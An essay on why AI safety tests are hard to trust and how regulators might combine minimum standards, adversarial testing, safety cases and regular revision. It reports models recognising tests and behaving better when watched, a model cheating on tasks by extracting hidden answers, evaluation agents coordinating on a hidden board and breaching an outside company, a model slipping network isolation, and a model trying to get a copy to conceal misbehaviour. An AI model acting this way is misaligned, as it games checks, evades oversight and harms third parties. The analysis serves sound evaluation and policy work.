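Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured the ability directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one test and one real conversation picked at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a group of humans scored 92%. Both models and people were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots. But the researchers had asked the models to look for tests, so the result doesn't show how often a model would consider whether it was being tested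 without being asked.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and they found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

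Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves in 0.4% of all tests, it misbehaves in 4% of those it doesn't recognise. If it never suspects a test in real use, its rate there would also be 4%, ten times the official figure. These assumptions are invented and fairly pessimistic, but the test score alone isn't enough to rule them out.

More recent models still do this. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed substantial "reasoning about the evaluation environment", but its report gives no rate.

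### One model, three scores

METR mainly wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave Sol more than 100 software tasks. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task rules out. In one case, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

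The result depends on how the tester counts attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the tester excludes the tasks on which the model cheated. Applying the same three rules to Sol gave very different time horizons.

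| How cheating counts | Score in the 100-task example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Excluding the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks, which explains much of the very wide range in the second row. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

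Each rule has some merit. A customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities may not want to count it that way, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it, and finding an unintended way around an obstacle is itself a skill. But finding a bug in a test doesn't show that a model could do 270 hours of skilled work. If a law prohibited the release of models with a time horizon above 100 hours, Sol would pass under two of the rules and fail under the third, so the law would have to specify the rule before anyone ran the test.

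METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence is weaker than an independent measurement. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

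METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect something worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator would therefore need to know why violations fell, whereas an ordinary performance standard treats any drop as an improvement. METR thinks nobody can establish the reason without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

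### When the test environment fails

In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI evaluation of their hacking ability breached Hugging Face. In its August report on the incident, METR counted about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scored rather than steal the answers. According to OpenAI's report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

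Most obviously, a safety test harmed a company that had nothing to do with it. The incident also casts doubt on the statistics from such tests. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way past some protection. If they work separately, about one will succeed. If that agent shares its method with the rest, hundreds could succeed, and a tester who thought the agents were isolated would badly overestimate each agent's chance of succeeding alone. Like a mock attack on a nuclear plant, an AI test needs separate protection in case something real goes wrong, and someone has to check that this protection works.

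### Does a safety test need a causal theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, think AI testing has a more basic problem than leaked questions or faulty environments. A test covers only a few cases, so a regulator needs some reason to believe the results will hold in other cases. For crash tests, that reason comes from physics. Force equals mass times acceleration, and a slower crash involves less deceleration, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should also withstand one at 30. In drug trials, researchers use biology and chemistry to decide which patient traits, such as weight, the trial needs to represent.

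Nobody has a comparable theory for the deep learning models behind chatbots. These models contain billions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit patterns in data, and researchers can't tell which features of a request produced a given answer. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests, some dangerous and some safe. The toy passes by refusing every request that contains the word "help", which happens to appear in all the dangerous requests and none of the safe ones. It would still answer a dangerous request that left the word out.

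The comparison makes crash tests look a bit better than they are. Early airbags killed people in minor accidents, although they had protected the dummy in a more serious test crash. A causal theory also isn't enough by itself. Engineers understood exhaust chemistry well in 2009, but that didn't help a regulator when cars used different pollution controls during its test than on the road.

A theory isn't always necessary, either. A pollster can predict an election without knowing why people vote as they do, provided the sample resembles the voters. Similarly, a regulator could estimate how often a model gets real requests wrong by testing it on a random sample of them. Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers keep changing a model until it passes, which can happen by luck even if the questions are hidden. If a bad model has a 10% chance of passing and a developer submits 20 versions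 with independent results, at least one will pass 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the regulator can limit the number of attempts or draw a new sample for each.

Sampling fails against attackers because they deliberately look for requests unlike those in the sample. Stanovsky and colleagues' argument is therefore weaker for ordinary mistakes than for misuse. This is a problem for them because they are mainly concerned with malfunctions, but it makes their argument more relevant to safeguards.

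Unannounced tests partly solve this problem. Examiners could open ordinary accounts and send requests at random times, with nothing to distinguish them from customers. If neither the developer nor the model can identify the examiner, neither can give the examiner special treatment, however the model works. The tests must be realistic, which is hard when the model is an agent that would normally work with a whole company's files and email. Examiners can check realism by asking the model to sort their tests from real transcripts and seeing whether it does better than chance. Perfect realism matters less for openly dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help with a nerve agent because the request looks like a test, it will probably refuse a real poisoner for the same reason. Unannounced tests still cover only the attacks that examiners think of.

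A company that monitors its model after release can observe what happens instead of having to predict it. Monitoring can also find problems that are too rare to show up in a test. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of producing one, while a service that handles ten million requests a day will produce about ten a day. The monitor still has to recognise them, and the model may hide the evidence. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Monitoring may also catch a problem too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies before regulators tightened their tests.

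The third reply is to test AI only for narrow uses. For a program that reads X-rays, testing on a large sample of X-rays from the hospitals that will use it should predict its mistakes fairly well, at least until the equipment or the patients change. But a narrow purpose isn't enough if users can still say anything to the system, as a child could to the toy. Likewise, a rule against helping anyone make a nerve agent has to hold for every possible way of asking, which can be very hard to verify.

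Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating AI by use. For high-risk uses, such as medical devices and border control, they would require a human to oversee the AI's decisions, regardless of its test scores. Games and spam filters would carry warning labels. A doctor can catch a misread X-ray, though Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that human overseers may end up approving everything. Human oversight protects much less against misuse, because the person using the system may be the attacker.

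## Combining minimum requirements, adversarial tests and regular revision

A list of required measures goes out of date, a test covers only the attacks that testers tried, and a company can follow a thorough plan that turns out to be wrong. Because these weaknesses differ, a regulator can use one kind of rule to make up for the weaknesses of another. A spending limit on an AI agent, for example, reduces the damage even when an attacker finds a trick that no tester thought of.

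There is not yet an agreed way to judge safeguards, compare them or strengthen them as models become more capable, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. But early versions of most of the parts of a common standard exist.

### FAR.AI's minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026, alongside its comparison of four models. The standard requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" against a set of common jailbreak techniques and combinations. No such jailbreak that an attacker knows or could readily discover may reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI drew the attacks for its comparison from the same set.

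*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as "built entirely from defenses that peer developers have already deployed", which makes it sound like a list of defences. It is really a list of attacks, chosen because known defences can stop them. Timm and colleagues recommend five measures separately:

| Recommended measure | Reason |
|---|---|
| Monitor the model's reasoning | It may reveal that the model is complying even when the final answer is disguised |
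| Monitor signals inside the model | These can be harder to fool than a filter that reads only text |
| Filter requests and answers independently | Filters catch openly harmful content and known attacks |
| Train the model to rank its instructions | A user shouldn't be able to switch off the safety rules |
| Test combinations of attacks | Techniques often work better together than alone |

The five measures resemble the deemed-to-satisfy solutions in a building code, except that a developer who adopts them all still has to pass the test. A developer who finds a better method can ignore them.

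A standard based on what competitors already do has the advantage of being achievable, since two of the four models passed. But it may be harder to meet than FAR.AI suggests. FAR.AI says in its announcement that published methods can fix the gaps, but Timm and colleagues attribute the best safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A law that adopted the standard would probably need to give new developers time to catch up.

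The standard also doesn't establish whether the best current safeguards are good enough. If every leading developer had weak protection against biological misuse, a rule based on common practice would accept it.

### Two objections to a minimum

The first objection is that any fixed list goes out of date. FAR.AI's list should last longer than a list of required filters because it leaves the choice of defence open. It is also hard to memorise because an examiner can draw a new sample of combinations for every test. But each sample only combines techniques already on the list, so FAR.AI has to issue a new version when attackers invent others. It plans periodic updates and has left adaptive attacks for a later version.

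A security rating can quickly become outdated. In the security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 fell from 91.03 to 73.31 between two editions in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 91.49 to 74.73. The test may have become harder, or the services offered under those names may have changed. Either way, a customer who relied on the older score would have had too much confidence in the model.

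The second objection is that a model may comply and still be easy to break. FAR.AI accepts this, so a regulator could use the standard to reject models but not to approve them. Suppose the minimum test costs $20,000, a serious adaptive test costs $200,000, and half of ten models fail the minimum. Testing all ten adaptively would cost $2 million. Screening them first and adaptively testing only the five that pass would cost $1.2 million, and the developers of the other five would learn sooner that their models had failed. FAR.AI suggests using the standard to focus limited testing budgets and as a condition for selling to governments.

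### An argument that someone can attack

A safety case is meant to show why an adaptive test's result should hold after release, which even a good test doesn't show. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for advanced AI, where the developer would have to explain why its system is safe enough.

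A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a chemist with an ordinary account and forty hours won't get usable help with a poison. The developer breaks this into smaller claims: the model refuses nearly all such requests, a filter catches most of the rest, and the company closes the accounts of people who keep trying. The developer must give evidence for each claim and state the assumptions that connect the evidence to real use.

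Writing the argument down makes it easier to spot assumptions that a list of test scores would leave out, such as whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose a developer has three layers of protection, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get through all three. But an attack that gets past one layer may be more likely to get past the others. If it has a 50% chance of getting past each of the remaining two, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of attacks get through, 25 times as many. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) therefore describes testing safeguards both separately and together. A reviewer could also use the column-removal method from blast engineering, assuming that one layer has failed completely and checking whether the rest of the case still supports the claim.

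In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

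The accompanying guidelines were fairly concrete, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in their tasks. They should attack their own containment to find gaps, and store records of what agents do where nobody can edit them. They should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition would block progress. The guidelines covered only training, not deployment.

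The safety reviews in OpenAI's November policy also cover public release. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour, and more on the model's training and other controls once the model has wider access. A model that was safe in a sealed environment may not be safe with access to someone's email, so a safety case for release can't simply repeat the one for training.

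OpenAI mostly checks its own case. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The group may also review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. These reviewers know the system well, but they work for, or oversee, the organisation that wants to release the model. An outside reviewer with the power to block the release would be a better check, provided they understood the evidence.

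The developer also needs to specify what would refute the case. For the claim about the chemist, the developer could agree in advance that the case fails if more than one of 50 qualified testers gets usable help, if the filter misses more than 5% of a hidden set of dangerous requests, or if the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test. Without such conditions, the developer can dismiss each bad result as an exception.

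A recent failure shows how this would work for containment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November policy, describes how a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The failure was a counterexample to any argument that the isolation would hold, and the sensible response was to stop relying on that argument until OpenAI had repaired the isolation and tested it again.

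### Checking after approval

Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, extend testing beyond the people a developer hires. Hale (2026) reported in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* that OpenAI raised its rewards for security researchers in November 2026. A large unclaimed reward is some evidence that a safeguard is strong, but only if skilled people tried to claim it.

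Many researchers may not look for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies have inconsistent procedures for reporting jailbreaks, use confidentiality agreements to suppress publication and have an incentive to play down what researchers find. Looking for a jailbreak can itself break a company's rules, and the legal protection that companies offer to people who report ordinary security flaws may not apply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he knows the problem from experience and also has a stake in it. A rule that requires a bounty should also require legal protection for anyone who follows the reporting procedure.

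The company must then repair the flaw by a deadline. If 200 people a day copy a published jailbreak, a two-day deadline limits the total to 400 people, while a 30-day deadline allows 6,000. But a company can meet either deadline by blocking only the exact wording reported. Timm and colleagues expected copied public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch them, so they adapted the underlying methods instead. A repair should count only if it also stops new variants written by someone who hasn't seen the patch.

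OpenAI's published deadlines cover its response to an alert rather than the repair. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing it covers. IT之家 reports that by November the company could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

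With these times, an agent can continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, and people spend nearly all of that hour deciding what to do. This is much better than the Hugging Face attack, which lasted for days, but an hour is still too long if a single answer can do the damage.

Outside evaluators can look for problems that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Depending on the task, assessors may get unreleased models,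 source code, training data and interviews with staff.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

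The approved list is the more serious limitation. An employee who knows of a hidden problem is unlikely to report it to an outsider if the outsider must first tell the employer. Company disclosures can also leave outsiders unsure how complete their information is. OpenAI disclosed six new incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). ITPro reports that California sued the company in November and that the state's attorney general said there had been 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The two counts may use different definitions, which an assessor with free access to the records could check.

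### When the test was faulty

Testers make mistakes too, and they may discover them months after a model has passed. A commentary in SC Media proposes giving customers the right to learn whether a faulty test environment affected their results. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in a test run by an outside firm, Irregular. Irregular later found that the same fault in one test scenario had caused the incidents its customers disclosed.

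Under the proposal, the evaluator keeps a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, its actual network access and the settings of the model and its safeguards. If the evaluator later finds a serious fault, it must notify everyone whose tests used the faulty setup, even if the fault appeared during another customer's test. Any customer can also ask the evaluator to check its past runs for the fault. The records work like batch numbers in a food recall, which let a factory find the affected packets without destroying everything it has sold.

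The commentary is mainly about tests that escape into the real world, but the same records would help when a fault makes a score wrong. An attack program that never started would make a weak safeguard look strong. A regulator should be able to demand the review as well, because developers have little reason to question a result they like. If a fault caused five good models to fail and five bad ones to pass, and only developers could ask for a review, the developers of the good models would ask and the bad models would stay on the market.

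### Buildings, servers and downloads

How much any of this helps depends on whether someone can still change the product.

| | Building | Model on the company's servers | Model with released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a flaw | Owners must alter each building, often at great cost | The company changes its own system, and all users get the repair | The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch |
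| Withdrawing the product | The owner can close the building | The company can switch the model off | The developer can't recall existing copies |
| Outside protection | Guards and barriers | Filters, monitoring and account bans | Whatever the person running the copy chooses to keep |

Regular revision is much more useful for a hosted model than for a building because a company can repair a hosted model in days. But the company can weaken the model just as quickly, perhaps because customers complained about refusals. An inspector who approves a staircase can be fairly sure it will still be there next year, but approval of a hosted model should apply only to the version and settings that the examiner tested.

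Released weights combine the worst features of both, because they spread like software but nobody can repair every copy. If there is a 3% chance each month that someone finds a reliable way round a model's protection, a company that repairs each flaw in three days can expect about two days of exposure over two years (24 × 0.03 × 3). For released weights, the same monthly risk means a 52% chance (1 − 0.97²⁴) that someone will break the protection within two years, and it then stays broken for every copy in circulation.

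The test before release therefore has to be stricter. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a modest amount of further training may restore dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a model. Testers of a model with open weights should be free to retrain it and remove its filters, because real attackers can do both. An expiry date on the approval would do little except stop new downloads from the official source.

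### When to test again

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written partly to comply with EU law, uses both dates and events to trigger reviews of safety reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or if new connections to other systems increase the risk. According to a forum post titled *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's first framework, a 2023 draft, required new tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled.

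Computing power is easy to measure, but it only shows when the model has changed, and attackers can improve while the model stays the same. A new kind of attack should therefore trigger a test of every system that might be vulnerable, and a further test on a fixed date should catch whatever nobody noticed. Small updates need a cheaper check, or companies will put off security repairs to avoid paying for a full test.

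A regulator can estimate how long an approval should last. Suppose attackers must need at least 20 hours to break a system, testers work on it for 80 hours without success, and better AI tools halve the time an attacker needs every four months. The system has two halvings to spare (80 to 40 to 20), so the approval should last eight months. In general,

life of the approval = halving time × log₂(hours tested / hours required).

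If attackers' tools improve twice as fast, the same test is good for only four months. Nobody knows the halving time precisely, and the formula fails if someone publishes a working attack, which can cut the time needed from 80 hours to a minute overnight. But the formula shows why the three or five years between assessments of federal buildings would be far too long for AI. AI also helps defenders, who can search for flaws with the same tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this a "defender's window" that may not last. It argues for agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as models improve, which is reasonable as long as somebody sets dates for the revisions.

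### An illustration: an agent that gives refunds

The following example specification uses invented numbers. An online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. It normally refunds about $3,800 a day in 95 payments. A wrongful refund is one that the shop's written policy doesn't allow, judged from the order records.

| Part | Requirement | Weakness it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defined attacker | A skilled person with an ordinary customer account, AI tools and 20 hours, who can hide instructions in messages and attachments but has no help from staff | Without a defined attacker, "secure" could mean anything |
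| Required result | Fewer than 14% of such attackers obtain a wrongful refund, while the agent correctly handles at least 90% of genuine requests | Required measures may not work, and an agent that refuses everyone would be secure but useless |
| Minimum measures | Refunds only to the original card; a person must approve anything above $200 per order or $400 per customer per month; automatic refunds stop at $5,000 a day; staff check 20 random refunds daily; the agent can't edit its logs | The testers may miss an attack |
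| Test budget | 1,000 hours at $120 an hour, or $120,000: 20 testers attack the real system and five attack deliberately weakened copies, for 40 hours each, without knowing which they have | A failed attack may only mean that the testers were bad |
| Expiry date | Six months, or sooner if the model, its tools or the refund limits change, or if a new attack works on similar agents | Attackers improve and systems change |
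| Response to failure | Stop automatic refunds within an hour; repair within seven days; resume only after the system withstands 50 new variants of the attack | The company may patch only the reported wording |
| Faulty test | The evaluator identifies affected runs within 14 days, and any approval based on them lapses until a retest | A pass may be the result of a broken test |

The system passes if none of the 20 testers breaks it and at least four of the five weakened copies fail. A system that attackers could break 14% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing (0.86²⁰). However, a good system that attackers could break 2% of the time would still fail about a third of the time. The shop should therefore get a second attempt with new testers, but not many more, since a system with the 14% break rate would have about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

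The testers get 40 hours, twice the defined attacker's 20, in case attackers become twice as fast over the six months. A small shop couldn't afford $120,000 twice a year, but the company that supplies the agent could spread the cost over all its customers. Each shop would then check only its own refund limits and connections.

The first person to develop an attack would earn little from it. Even with a 14% chance of success, 20 hours of skilled work would earn an average of $56 from one account before a person had to approve further refunds. Someone who copied a published attack could do it in minutes and use many accounts, so the shop also needs a daily limit on refunds made without approval. That limit creates a smaller weakness, because a vandal could deliberately use it up and make honest customers wait for a person to approve their refunds.

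A patient thief would stay below the limit. Five wrongful refunds of $200 would bring an ordinary day's total to $4,800 without setting off the alarm. If staff check 20 of the day's 100 refunds at random, they have about a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five. Over three days the chance rises to about 97%, but by then the thief has taken $3,000. Random checks work only if the employee can recognise a wrongful refund from the order records. If the thief's account of a missing parcel would convince a person too, a more secure agent won't help, and the shop needs better delivery records.
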